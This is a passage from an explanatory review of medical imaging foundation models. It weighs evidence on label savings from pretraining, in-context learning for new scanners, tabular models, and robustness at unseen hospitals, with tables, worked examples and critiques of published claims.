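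The team started with a network trained to classify photographs from JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million labelled images. They then continued training it with SimCLR on unlabelled medical images, such as 2,287,716 photographs of the retina. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole network on labelled medical images from one site. To simulate a move to a new site, they tested the model on images from another site, either with no further training or after fine-tuning it on some or all of that site's labelled training images.

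REMEDIS is a set of models rather than a single general one, with a separate encoder for each kind of image and a separate fine-tuned version for each task. The published article, *Robust and data-efficient generalization of self-supervised machine learning for diagnostic imaging* (2023), covers six imaging domains and 15 test datasets.

The table compares REMEDIS with a strong baseline that skipped the contrastive step. The scores are AUCs, except for skin conditions, where they show how often the right condition was among the model's top three. The last column shows how many training labels from the new site REMEDIS needed to match the baseline trained on all of them. The counts for the two tissue-slide tasks are approximate.

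| Task and change of site | Baseline, no new labels | REMEDIS, no new labels | Baseline, all new labels | REMEDIS, all new labels | Labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, US to Australia and New Zealand | 0.755 | 0.763 | 0.844 | 0.864 | 33% (5,744) |
| Diabetic macular oedema, Thailand to Australia | 0.718 | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.816 | 7% (182) |
| Chest X-ray findings, Stanford to NIH | 0.785 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 17% (4,700) |
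| Cancer in lymph nodes, breast cancer to bowel cancer | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.958 | 6% (150) |
| Bowel cancer survival, earlier to later patients | 0.664 | 0.712 | 0.760 | 0.798 | 14% (57) |
| Breast cancer on mammograms, UK to US | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.734 | 0.750 | 9% (1,489) |

REMEDIS did better on every task, by 0.008 to 0.085 with no new labels and by 0.010 to 0.061 with all of them, so its advantage remained as labels were added. Still, the scores were often modest. Even after training on all 17,178 American mammography cases, REMEDIS scored 0.750 in the United States, compared with 0.870 on the British data.

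The baseline started from the same JFT-300M weights as REMEDIS, and Azizi and colleagues tuned its training settings just as thoroughly, so the comparison largely isolates the benefit of the contrastive step. They also tested a weaker baseline pretrained on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs. They didn't train a network from scratch, because earlier work suggested it would do worse, so the study doesn't measure how many labels REMEDIS saves compared with no pretraining.

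A later test was less favourable. *Rethinking Domain‐Specific Pretraining by Supervised or Self‐Supervised Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification* compared REMEDIS and another chest X-ray model with counterparts pretrained on ImageNet, using X-rays from Guangzhou and Pakistan. The experiments started with no labels, and a program chose which images to label. The medical models were significantly better in only two of eight experiments. In one of the others, REMEDIS scored lower than its ImageNet counterpart (p = 0.996 in a one-sided test for a REMEDIS advantage).

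### What the range of 1% to 33% hides

According to the published summary, REMEDIS needed 1% to 33% of the retraining data to match supervised models. Google's announcement, *Robust and efficient medical imaging with self-supervision* (Azizi and Culp, 2023), describes this as a 3- to 100-fold reduction. The range combines comparisons with two baselines. In the 2022 version, REMEDIS needed 1% to 31% of the data to match the weaker baseline and 6% to 33% to match the strong one, so the largest reduction against the strong baseline was about 17-fold.

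The number of labels a percentage represents also depends on how many the new site had. In the eye task, 7% was 182 photographs, which a hospital could plausibly label for a single project. In the skin task, 33% was 5,744 cases.

More importantly, the range counts only training labels from the new site. The chest X-ray model had already learned from 201,055 labelled images at the original site. The team also used labelled validation images from the new site to choose training settings (17,723 for chest X-rays and 643 for the eye task). They chose these settings using all of the new site's training labels, then reused them in the experiments with fewer labels. A hospital with only 182 labelled photographs couldn't have followed this procedure, although the team argues, correctly, that choosing settings separately for each smaller set could have improved the results.

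A model that matches a baseline may still not be good enough to use. In the eye task, REMEDIS needed 182 labels to match the baseline's AUC of 0.755, which would be disappointing for many clinical purposes. On chest X-rays, it scored 0.835 with all the labels, below the team's estimate of 0.869 for radiologists.

Azizi and colleagues estimated the working time saved by multiplying the number of labels avoided by the time each would take. At one minute per skin case, avoiding 11,578 labels saves 193 hours. At ten minutes per tissue slide, avoiding 16,872 labels in the lymph node task saves 2,812 hours. This estimate is less informative when the label doesn't come from a clinician reading the image. The eye labels came from a second type of scan, and the mammography labels came from biopsies over a 39-month period. In those cases, the hospital mainly saves waiting time and the cost of tests.

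### Where the curves meet

A curve of accuracy against the number of labels is more informative than a single percentage. Al-Masud's team fitted such curves with the formula

error = C · N^(−α) + L₀

where N is the number of labelled training examples and the error is 1 minus the AUC. C sets the size of the error that more labels can remove, α sets how quickly it falls, and L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited labels.

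Suppose a network trained from scratch has C = 2, α = 0.5 and L₀ = 0.10, and pretraining halves C. With 100 labels, the AUC is 0.70 from scratch and 0.80 with pretraining. With 10,000 labels, the AUCs are 0.88 and 0.89. The pretrained model always needs a quarter as many labels to reach the same AUC, but its AUC advantage at equal label counts shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01. Pretraining can therefore save 75% of the labels whether it improves AUC by a large amount or a negligible one.

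If both models have the same L₀, as here, the curves approach each other but never meet. They would cross if pretraining raised L₀. If it raised L₀ to 0.12, the two models would perform equally well at 2,500 labels, and training from scratch would be better beyond that.

Al-Masud's team measured how well models predicted echocardiogram findings from ECGs as the training data shrank. They repeatedly halved the data, down to 1/128 of the full set, and compared three pretrained models with S4, a small network that they trained from scratch. S4 was the stronger of their two from-scratch baselines. All three pretrained models outperformed S4 at every data size tested.

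They also calculated what share of S4's labels each pretrained model needed to reach the same AUC when S4 had between 250 and 1,000.

| Pretrained model | Share of S4's labels needed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 11–42% | 2.4- to 9-fold |
| ECG-CPC | 21–40% | 2.5- to 4.8-fold |
| ECGFounder | 30–62% | 1.6- to 3.3-fold |

The paper's summary reports a 3.3- to 9-fold improvement, which matches the best figures for ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA but omits the worst. ECGFounder's saving also excludes the labels for 10.7 million ECGs used in its pretraining.

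Two of the pretrained models' curves crossed. ECG-JEPA learned quickly at first, so it was better than ECG-CPC with fewer than about 1,000 labelled ECGs, but ECG-CPC was better with more. A developer who chooses an encoder from a test with 200 labels could therefore pick the wrong one for a project with 20,000.

On some other tasks, predicting patients' deterioration, death or admission to intensive care, none of the eight pretrained models significantly beat S4 when trained on all the labels. Al-Masud and colleagues didn't plot performance against the number of labels for these tasks, so it's unclear whether pretraining helped when there were fewer. CardioLoom, by contrast, still outperformed a network trained from scratch even with all the labels.

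*SS-DPPN* (2025), a study of heart sounds, also found that the advantage of pretraining shrank as labels were added. With 25% of the labels, the pretrained model's F1 score was more than 10% higher than the supervised baseline's, in relative terms. The baseline needed 75% of the labels to approach that level.

Some tasks already need few labels, so a pretrained model can save little. *Quality versus quantity of training datasets for artificial intelligence–based whole liver segmentation* scored models on how closely their liver outlines overlapped with expert outlines, with 1.0 being perfect. The score was already 0.961 with 56 training scans and levelled off at about 0.970 beyond 710. A model trained on 244 carefully selected and checked scans did about as well as models trained on 1,420 or more scans of mixed quality.

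### Why the choice of comparison matters

Very large label savings can reflect a weak baseline. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for 21 chest X-ray findings with between 5 and 1,000 positive cases. Their baseline was a network pretrained on everyday photographs, with its weights kept fixed. They estimated that it would need 2,545 positive cases of lung fibrosis to reach an AUC of 0.90, while XraySigLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and text, would need 8. But a hospital without a medical foundation model would normally fine-tune the photograph network on its own X-rays, which would probably make it perform much better.

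These counts are also rough, because the team extrapolated them from curves fitted to small samples. For atelectasis, the curve predicted that XraySigLIP would reach an AUC of 0.90 with 67 positive cases, but its measured AUC with all the available cases was 0.81. The negatives were X-rays on which the relevant organ looked normal, which makes the task easier than telling one disease from another.

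The study does show large differences between medical encoders. For lung masses, the AUC was 0.71 with the network trained on photographs, 0.81 with Rad-DINO, which was trained on medical images alone, and 0.86 and 0.96 with two models also trained on text. This agrees with the finding that reports help most when labels are scarce. However, a program extracted the study's labels from radiology reports, so models trained on similar text may have had an advantage.

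*VoxForge* (2026) also compares pretrained models with each other. With a fixed encoder and a quarter of the labels, VoxForge scored 88.1% for overlap on heart scans, while a rival fixed encoder scored 88.2% with all the labels. This shows that VoxForge is the better encoder for this purpose, but since both models were pretrained, it doesn't show that pretraining saves three quarters of the labels.

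*KneePreM* (2026) gives a fairer comparison because only the starting weights differ. For each knee MRI task, it used the same network, training settings and data split, and started from random weights, weights pretrained on labelled abdominal scans, or weights pretrained on unlabelled scans. It then reduced the training data while keeping the validation and test sets the same.

### The labels that pretraining doesn't save

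Pretraining reduces the number of labels a model needs to learn a task. It has no effect on the number a hospital needs to find out whether the model works. If a test includes n patients with the disease and the model's sensitivity is p, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model with a sensitivity of 90% is tested on 50 diseased patients, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 138 diseased patients. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to establish the correct diagnosis for about 2,760 people to find that many. These numbers are the same for a foundation model that learned from 10 labelled cases and for a network that learned from 100,000.

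Testing can therefore become the larger share of the work. In one KneePreM experiment, the smallest training set had four labelled examinations and the test set had five. Five examinations are enough for a research comparison but far too few to show that a model is safe at a new hospital.

Counting only training labels can also understate the work required, because someone has to find the positive cases first. Nechaev and colleagues suggest that 50 to 100 positive cases are often enough for competitive accuracy. Their training sets had five negatives for each positive, so 50 positives meant 300 X-rays. If a finding appears in 1% of X-rays, someone would have to look through about 5,000 to find 50 positives, unless reports or billing codes can narrow the search.

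How well a model does with few labels also depends on where the labeled slides come from. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested pathology models on sarcomas, a group of rare cancers, with one to eight training slides per diagnosis. All the foundation models beat an older network, and one of them, TITAN, did well with just one slide per diagnosis. But every model did better when the training slides came from the same scanner as the test slides. A hospital using a different scanner can't assume that the published number of labels will be enough.

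*Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI for eye disease, warns that a model that transfers efficiently can transfer a device's bias just as efficiently. Each hospital therefore needs its own labelled test cases, with diagnoses from a reliable reference standard. It also needs labelled cases to set the alert threshold, as the differences between hospitals using Epic's sepsis model showed, and these must be separate from the test cases.

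## Can a model learn a new medical task from examples in its prompt?

Fine-tuning and linear probes need a training run for every new task. In-context learning needs none. A user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, such as three X-rays with their diagnoses, and then adds the X-ray in question. The model computes

answer = f(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; W)

where x₁ to xₖ are the example images, y₁ to yₖ are their correct answers, x is the new image and W stands for the weights. Fine-tuning changes W. In-context learning leaves W alone and changes the rest of the input, so the same model can give a different answer for the same X-ray if the user swaps the examples. Nothing carries over to the next prompt unless the user includes the examples again.

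### The new-scanner claim

Moor and colleagues hoped that this ability would solve distribution shift. They predicted that a hospital could teach generalist medical AI to read X-rays from a new scanner by showing it "a small set of examples", whereas a conventional model would need retraining on an entirely new dataset. They cited no test of this prediction. They also overstated the contrast, since REMEDIS needed only 182 labelled photographs from a new site to match its baseline in the eye task.

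In a simplified example, suppose that healthy lungs have an average brightness of 100 on the old scanner and lungs with pneumonia 120, and a model flags everything above 110. A new scanner adds 40 to every image, so the model now flags nearly everyone. The hospital then puts two labeled images in the prompt, one of a healthy lung at 140 and one of a lung with pneumonia at 160. If training has taught the model to compare new images with the examples, it can move the dividing line to 150 without changing its weights.

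Two examples are too few to place that line reliably, however. If brightness varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10, the midpoint between one healthy and one diseased example has a standard deviation of 10/√2, or about 7. An error of 10 would put the line at the brightness of the average healthy patient. With k examples of each kind, the midpoint's standard deviation is 10/√(2k), which is about 2 for ten of each.

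### Where the ability comes from

In-context learning became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, a generative language model from OpenAI. Like Comet, such a model learns to predict the next token, but in long stretches of text. Much text repeats a pattern, such as a list of questions with answers, and a model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines predicts the later ones better. Ordinary training therefore rewards learning from examples, even though nobody labels them as examples.

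An encoder trained only by contrast or reconstruction does not learn to use examples in this way. RETFound's encoder takes one retinal image and CheXzero's takes one X-ray, so any other images the user has don't affect the embedding. A separate program can compare embeddings and copy the label of the closest match, but the encoder cannot take examples as input. Moor and colleagues' proposal therefore combines two technologies, and evidence that pretrained encoders reduce the need for labels does not show that a model can learn from its prompt.

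Generative training also isn't enough to make a model learn from examples in its prompt. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tested seven fairly small models on captioning everyday photographs. Models trained on documents that mixed several images with text generally improved with more examples, while those trained on single image–caption pairs got worse, and one of these scored zero with eight or more examples.

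The team then replaced the example images with black rectangles and kept the captions. Most models did about as well as before, so they were learning mainly from the text. A model can learn the required format, the preferred wording and the range of possible answers from text alone. The result matters for the new-scanner claim because only the image shows what healthy lungs look like on the new machine.

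### Unusual anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested models on images in which the visual evidence was plain. The set had 100 images of rare anatomy, such as an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one, and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The questions were simple, for example how many kidneys the image shows. Three medical students averaged 83% on the rare anatomy and 91% on the typical. The three models that did best on the rare images scored far lower.

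| Model | Rare anatomy | Typical anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.8% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 81.0% |

These figures are for prompts without examples. The team then gave the same three models two examples each, on 170 image-question pairs, half of them rare and half typical. One example showed typical anatomy and the other rare anatomy, both with the correct answer to the same question. A model asked to count kidneys might have just seen a fused kidney with the answer "one". The gap between rare and typical images did not close.

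A plain statement in the prompt had a much larger effect. When Mayer and colleagues told GPT-5 that an image probably showed rare anatomy, and what the answer would be in that case, its accuracy on rare images rose from 44% to 95%. On typical images, where the hint was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 42%. The models' answers depended heavily on cues in the prompt about the likely answer, which fits the result with the blacked-out images.

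The test involves rare anatomy, not unfamiliar equipment, so it is only indirect evidence about the new-scanner claim. Two other benchmarks also found that examples help unevenly. *SMMILE* (2025) used problems written by clinical experts. Examples substantially helped only a few models, and even the best model answered only about half the questions correctly. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) gave models four examples per class for brain scans and found that the effect depended on the task.

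### One example, two tasks

*MEDGPT-OSS* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared its own medical model with five others, with and without a single randomly chosen example in the prompt. In one task, the models read a patient's notes and decided whether the patient was eligible for a clinical trial. In the other, they wrote the impression section of a chest X-ray report. The score for the first task is accuracy, and the score for the second measures how well the medical terms match those in the radiologist's text.

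| Model | Trial matching, no example | Trial matching, one example | X-ray impression, no example | X-ray impression, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT-oss | 48.8 | 55.6 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma | 31.0 | 52.2 | 38.4 | 38.3 |
| QoQ-Med | 45.2 | 47.4 | 41.4 | 40.7 |
| OctoMed | 41.0 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 30.9 |
| Lingshu | 52.1 | 48.9 | 43.8 | 40.3 |
| Hulu-Med | 51.0 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 41.5 |

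Zhang and colleagues present the rise from 48.8% to 55.6% as a sign that their model learns well from context, but that rise was on trial matching, which involves no images. On the X-ray task, the example made no difference to MedGPT-oss, and the other five models scored lower with it, some slightly and others clearly.

Even the largest gain, MedGemma's rise from 31% to 52% on trial matching, may reflect little improvement in medical judgment. The task offered four answers, so guessing would give 25%, and the scoring program counted any reply that did not exactly match an option as wrong. The example may have taught MedGemma how to phrase its reply, and the comparison can't separate that from better judgment about eligibility.

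### Choosing the examples

Examples chosen at random may be poor ones. In *MEDICL*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) varied the examples given to LLaVA-Med, an older medical model, without changing its weights. On open-ended questions from VQA-RAD, a set of clinicians' questions about radiology images, the model scored about 30% with no examples, 31.2% with random ones and 33.8% with those most similar to the question. Selecting examples by type of scan, body part and type of question, and discarding those whose answers the model could not reproduce, raised the score to 41.2%. Asking the model several times with different sets of examples and combining its answers raised it to 43.6%.

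The best prompting method still fell well short of fine-tuning the same model, which gave 61.5%. The score measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's reply, so it rewards similar wording as well as correct diagnosis. Park and colleagues attribute the larger gains on open-ended questions to replies imitating the style of the examples. The prompting method also involved some training, because one step used a small classifier trained on the benchmark's own answers.

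In two further tests, a poorer example bank hurt simple similarity search more than the full method. When the examples came from different collections than the questions, similarity search fell from 33.8% to 29.4%, which wiped out its benefit. With wrong labels on 10% of the examples, it fell to 28.1%. The full method lost less than two points in either case. But Park and colleagues warn that its advantage shrinks when the bank has no matching examples for a rare device or view. A hospital that has just installed a new scanner has no matching examples at first.

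### Tests on current models

The models in Mayer's experiment date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at some visual tasks. *RadContour* (2026) uses general-purpose models with fixed weights to outline structures on three-dimensional scans. In its comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 5.2. Its successor Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 82.5 a year later, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.4. Current models may therefore not fail on fused kidneys as GPT-5 did, although nobody appears to have published their results on the two-example test.

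*RadContour* also measured the effect of examples, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and 20 cases from each of ten benchmarks. The measure was the Dice score, which is twice the volume two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, here multiplied by 100. One labelled scan from another patient raised the score by 3.2 points, and three scans raised it by 4.7. The one-scan gain had a standard error of 2.1 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7 and includes zero.

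Examples helped when it was unclear what the model should outline, for instance because a dataset followed its own labelling convention, but not when the target was hard to see, as with small metastases or faint liver lesions. A new scanner could cause either problem, but a loss of accuracy on subtle disease is of the second kind.

### Models trained to use example images

Some researchers train image models specifically to learn from examples in the prompt, instead of relying on this ability to emerge as a by-product of language training. *Neuroverse3D* (2025), a model for brain scans, and *Medverse* (2025), which also covers other parts of the body, present the approach as a way to handle new kinds of data without fine-tuning.

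*General-purpose Medical Dense Prediction via Visual In-context Learning* (Bo, Koniusz and Zhang, 2026) shows how such training works. Each training step draws two labelled images from the same task. The model is given one image with its label as an example and learns to produce the label of the other. The model, GRAIL, takes its image features from a fixed DINOv3 encoder, a later member of the DINO family, which was trained without labels. A second network works out which part of the example corresponds to which part of the new image and carries the label across. The ability to use examples comes from separate training on a collection of more than 77,000 labelled images, in addition to the few labels needed for each new task.

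The team tested GRAIL on three kinds of unfamiliar problem. When it had to count objects, which it hadn't been trained to do, its counts were off by about six on average. It had learned to draw boxes on chest X-rays but not to outline anything on them. Given an example of an outline, it reached a Dice score of 81.9. It did much worse when the scanning method changed. After learning to outline abdominal organs on CT, it scored 48.8 on MRI, while the eight rival methods scored between 28 and 47. Its average for outlining on familiar kinds of data was 72.4, but that figure covers different datasets, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure the loss.

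Moving from CT to MRI is a far bigger change than replacing one X-ray machine with another, so a score of 48.8 doesn't refute the claim about new scanners. The score also doesn't show how much the example helped, because Bo and colleagues did not report results on MRI with a CT scan as the example. Their tasks also exclude diagnosing a whole image, which is what a pneumonia detector does.

Results also depend on which examples the user picks. *Context Matters* (2026) points out that the examples are the only information such a model has about the task, and that its outlines depend heavily on the composition of the examples, not just their number. A hospital that gets good results with one set of examples may get worse results with another.

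### Tables of past patients

Tabular foundation models, which don't handle images, are the closest match to Moor and colleagues' prompt with ten past virus patients. They work from a spreadsheet in which each row is a past patient, one column holds the outcome, and the others hold measurements such as age and haemoglobin. The model processes the whole table along with the new patient's row and predicts the missing outcome in one pass, without changing its weights.

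TabPFN, the best-known family, learns to do this from invented data. A program makes up millions of small datasets, each with its own random rules linking the columns to the outcome. For each dataset, the model sees some rows with outcomes and learns to predict the outcomes of others. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give the quantity that this training approximates:

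p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

D is the table of past patients, x is the new patient, y is the outcome and θ is a possible rule. The prediction is the average of all the possible rules' predictions, weighted by how plausible each rule is given the table.

Suppose there are only two possible rules, equally likely at first. Under rule A, 80% of patients with a fever and 10% of patients without one have the virus. Under rule B, 30% of patients have the virus, whether or not they have a fever. For a new patient with a fever, the estimated chance of infection starts at 55%. The table then shows five patients with a fever, four of them infected, and five without a fever, none of them infected. These outcomes have a probability of 0.048 under rule A and 0.00095 under rule B, so rule A is now about 98% likely and the estimate rises to 79%.

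The calculation also shows a gap in Moor and colleagues' example, in which all ten patients had the virus. Without uninfected patients for comparison, the model can't learn from the table which features distinguish the infected or how common the infection is, so it has to get both from elsewhere.

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) reports that the second version of TabPFN, a tabular model, outperformed all earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, and that the third accepts up to a million rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' report, lists medical studies that have used TabPFN models, including work on tuberculosis treatment, gestational diabetes and antibiotic dosing.

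Tabular foundation models are still vulnerable to distribution shift. In the invented datasets used for pretraining, the rows with outcomes and the rows to predict always follow the same rules, so the model is not trained to handle patients who differ from those in its table. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several of these models on data about credit, voting and lead exposure in children. All of them did worse under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060. Nguyen's team tried a version of TabPFN pretrained on data whose rules change over time, but it still did worse under shift.

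Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose an alarm. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict the model's original predictions for a new batch of patients while staying correct on known cases. If this is unusually easy, the new patients probably differ from those in the table. The alarm doesn't require the new patients' outcomes, but the proof that it will detect a shift applies only to extreme shifts.

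These failures occur when the table comes from the old setting. The new-scanner claim depends on the hospital supplying examples from the new scanner, so that the table and the patient come from the same setting. In principle this could work for X-rays too, if an encoder first turned each image into a row of numbers. Even then, the hospital would have to diagnose enough patients on the new scanner to fill the table. In-context learning removes the training run, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed.

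### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test needs a scanner whose images were not used to train the model. Developers of commercial models seldom list their training images, so a scanner released after the model is the safest choice. The hospital should run it alongside the old scanner and randomly assign patients to one or the other, so that only the equipment differs. The model must also be less accurate on the new scanner, since otherwise there is no lost accuracy for the examples to restore. The researchers would then compare several prompts on the same X-rays from the new scanner.

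| Examples in the prompt | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| None | Accuracy before any adaptation |
| From the old scanner | Benefit of seeing the format and the task |
| From the new scanner | Further benefit of seeing the new scanner's images |
| From the new scanner, images blacked out | Benefit of the example text alone |

Suppose the model has an AUC of 0.85 on the old scanner and 0.77 on the new one. Adding old-scanner examples to the prompt raises the new-scanner AUC to 0.81, and using new-scanner examples instead raises it to 0.83. The new-scanner examples recover 0.06 of the 0.08 loss, but only 0.02 of that gain comes from showing the model the new scanner. Without the old-scanner comparison in the table's second row, researchers would attribute the whole gain to showing it the new scanner.

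The researchers should repeat the test with many random sets of examples and report how much the results vary. They should also train a linear probe and fine-tune a task-specific model on the same labelled X-rays, to test the claim that prompting can replace retraining.

No published study appears to have done this. Bo's CT-to-MRI test lacks the comparison with old examples. Park's team changed the source of the examples and kept the questions the same, which is the reverse of the new-scanner problem. One of Nguyen's datasets holds out a hospital with different scanners and tissue stains, but the examples in the table came from the original hospitals. *Conquering the Retina* (2025) tested models on unfamiliar retinal scans without retraining, but its data contained only images and outlines, with no diagnoses.

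## Do foundation models hold up better at hospitals they have not seen?

Pretrained models tend to lose less accuracy at new hospitals than models trained from scratch, but they still lose some. Their embeddings contain information about which hospital the data came from, and a classifier can use that information as a shortcut.

REMEDIS did better than its baseline at every new site, but that baseline also started from pretrained weights. Kutlusan and Li (November 2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared an adapted foundation model with networks trained from scratch. They tuned those networks carefully, which makes their comparison fairer than most to the older approach.

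### Lesions in three kinds of image

The models had to outline polyps in colonoscopy images, lesions in breast ultrasound scans and skin lesions in dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of the skin). The foundation model was the smallest version of DINOv2, with 22.1 million weights. Kutlusan and Li added an output layer of 385 weights and adapted the encoder with LoRA at rank 32. In all, they trained 590,209 weights, 2.7% as many as in full fine-tuning.

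The comparison models were two U-Nets with about 8 million weights each. A U-Net, the usual design for this kind of task since 2015, condenses an image into a coarse summary and then rebuilds it into a full-size outline. One also had residual connections, which add each block's input to its output.

The table gives Dice scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1. "Home" marks test images from the same source as the training images.

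| Task (training images) | Test collection | Plain U-Net | Residual U-Net | Adapted DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps (1,305) | Kvasir, home | 0.880 | 0.861 | 0.888 |
| | CVC-ClinicDB, home | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.868 |
| | CVC-ColonDB | 0.738 | 0.724 | 0.769 |
| | ETIS | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.698 |
| | CVC-T | 0.841 | 0.794 | 0.867 |
| Breast (479) | BUSI, home | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| | BrEaST | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
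| | BUS-UCLM | 0.632 | 0.598 | 0.705 |
| Skin (2,075) | ISIC 2016 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| | ISIC 2017 | 0.834 | 0.836 | 0.872 |
| | PH2 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.925 |

DINOv2 scored highest on all eight outside collections, by 0.008 to 0.107. It had no advantage on test images from the collections used for training. On polyps it averaged 0.878 against the plain U-Net's 0.880, and on breast scans both U-Nets scored higher, although the 54 images in that test were also used to select the models.

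DINOv2 still lost accuracy on images from outside collections. Its average score on polyps fell by 0.10 between the home and outside collections, compared with 0.14 for the plain U-Net. On breast scans it fell by 0.09, compared with 0.17. Pretraining therefore removed roughly a third of the loss on polyps and nearly half on breast scans. Some of the remaining loss may be because the outside images were harder.

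More labelled data improved the U-Nets faster on home images than on outside ones. With 130 polyp images for training, the residual U-Net trailed DINOv2 by 0.10 on home images and 0.19 on outside images. With all 1,305, it matched DINOv2 on home images but still trailed by 0.07 on outside ones. On breast scans, it matched DINOv2 on home images with only 119 training images, but trailed by 0.07 to 0.10 on outside scans regardless of how many it trained on, so a developer who tested only on home scans would have missed DINOv2's advantage.

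As with label savings, a weak baseline would have exaggerated the benefit. On CVC-ColonDB, a previously published U-Net scored 0.512, while Kutlusan and Li's plain U-Net scored 0.738. Nearly all of that 0.226 gain came from a better training recipe. DINOv2 added only 0.031, but its lead would have appeared to be 0.257 if the foundation model had been compared with the published U-Net.

### What the foundation model missed

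DINOv2 was more likely to miss a small lesion altogether. It marked nothing on two breast scans and on 13 of the 798 polyp test images, all of which contained a polyp. The plain U-Net always marked something. Pretraining raised the average score most when there were only 130 training images, but DINOv2 also left the most polyps unmarked in that setting, with blank outputs for 58 of the 380 images in CVC-ColonDB. The residual U-Net had no blank outputs on that dataset.

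Resolution is a plausible cause. DINOv2 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches, so a polyp covering 1% of the image fills only two or three. Kutlusan and Li did not test this explanation directly.

The U-Nets' outlines of these small polyps were often poor, and counting near-misses as failures too changes the ranking. DINOv2 had a Dice score below 0.1 on 48 outside polyp images, compared with 54 for the plain U-Net and 69 for the residual one. On breast scans, the figures were 31, 57 and 60. But for software meant to draw a doctor's attention to a polyp, a rough outline in the right place may be much more useful than no outline.

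### How much adaptation it took

The pretrained DINOv2 outperformed the plain U-Net on the outside polyp images only after Kutlusan and Li tuned its encoder. With the encoder fixed and only the output layer trained, DINOv2 averaged 0.614, compared with 0.737 for the U-Net. Bias-only tuning, which trained 0.24% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, raised the average to 0.757. LoRA at rank 32 reached 0.778, and full fine-tuning reached 0.773.

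The other tasks needed less adaptation. Bias-only tuning beat LoRA on both outside breast image collections, although its learning rate had been tuned more thoroughly. On the skin task, LoRA did about as well at rank 4 as at rank 32. Kutlusan and Li looked for a measurable property of the images that would predict how much adaptation a task needs but found none, so developers have to find out by trial.

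### How independent were the outside images?

DINOv2 beat the plain U-Net on all eight collections, but only four of those wins, two on polyp images and two on breast scans, are both clear and on independent data. Kutlusan and Li found that all 60 images in CVC-T are exact copies of images in CVC-ColonDB. Leaving CVC-T out doesn't change the ranking (0.734 for DINOv2 against 0.685 for the plain U-Net on the remaining polyp images). Two of the skin collections came from the same archive as the training images. PH2 did not, but DINOv2 led there by only 0.008, less than the 0.013 by which one model's score changed when the researchers repeated its training.

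The comparison also can't show that a foundation model was necessary, since both U-Nets started from random weights. A U-Net with an encoder pretrained on labelled photographs might have closed some of the gap. SAM-Mamba, which combines a large pretrained encoder with a decoder for outlining polyps, has the best published score on CVC-ColonDB, 0.853. That result supports building task-specific models from foundation models more than replacing them with foundation models.

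### How strongly an encoder records the hospital

Researchers have measured hospital signals most thoroughly in pathology. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 tiles of tissue, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data. For each tile they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. Their robustness index is

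index = Σᵢ (neighbours of tile i with the same cancer type) / Σᵢ (neighbours of tile i from the same centre)

If the average tile has 30 neighbours with the same type of cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75, and the centre has more influence than the cancer type on which tiles the encoder places close together. A score of 1 means only that the two have equal influence. An encoder that placed the tiles at random would also score about 1, because the cancer types and the centres are equally varied in this dataset.

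Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of the ten foundation models tested to score above 1. It is a successor to Virchow, trained on about twice as many slides. Virchow and UNI2-h, another pathology encoder, each scored 0.93. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the older Phikon, which scored 0.84.

A simple classifier could identify which centre a tile came from using only the tile's embedding, with 93% to 99% accuracy depending on the encoder. Its accuracy for cancer type was only 69% to 83%, though some tiles may not contain enough information to identify the cancer.

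de Jong and colleagues also looked at cases in which the nearest neighbours gave the wrong cancer type. If the encoder took no account of the centre, about one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The mistakes were therefore not random. Tissue from the same centre looked alike to the encoder even when the disease was different.

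### Why PathoROB scores look different

PathoROB, a public benchmark by Kömen and colleagues that appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026, uses a revised index. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set out how it works. It ignores neighbours that match a tile in both disease and hospital, because either could explain the similarity, and neighbours that match in neither. It also excludes other tiles from the same slide. If D is the number of neighbours with the same disease from another hospital, and H is the number with a different disease from the same hospital, then

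PathoROB index = ΣD / (ΣD + ΣH)

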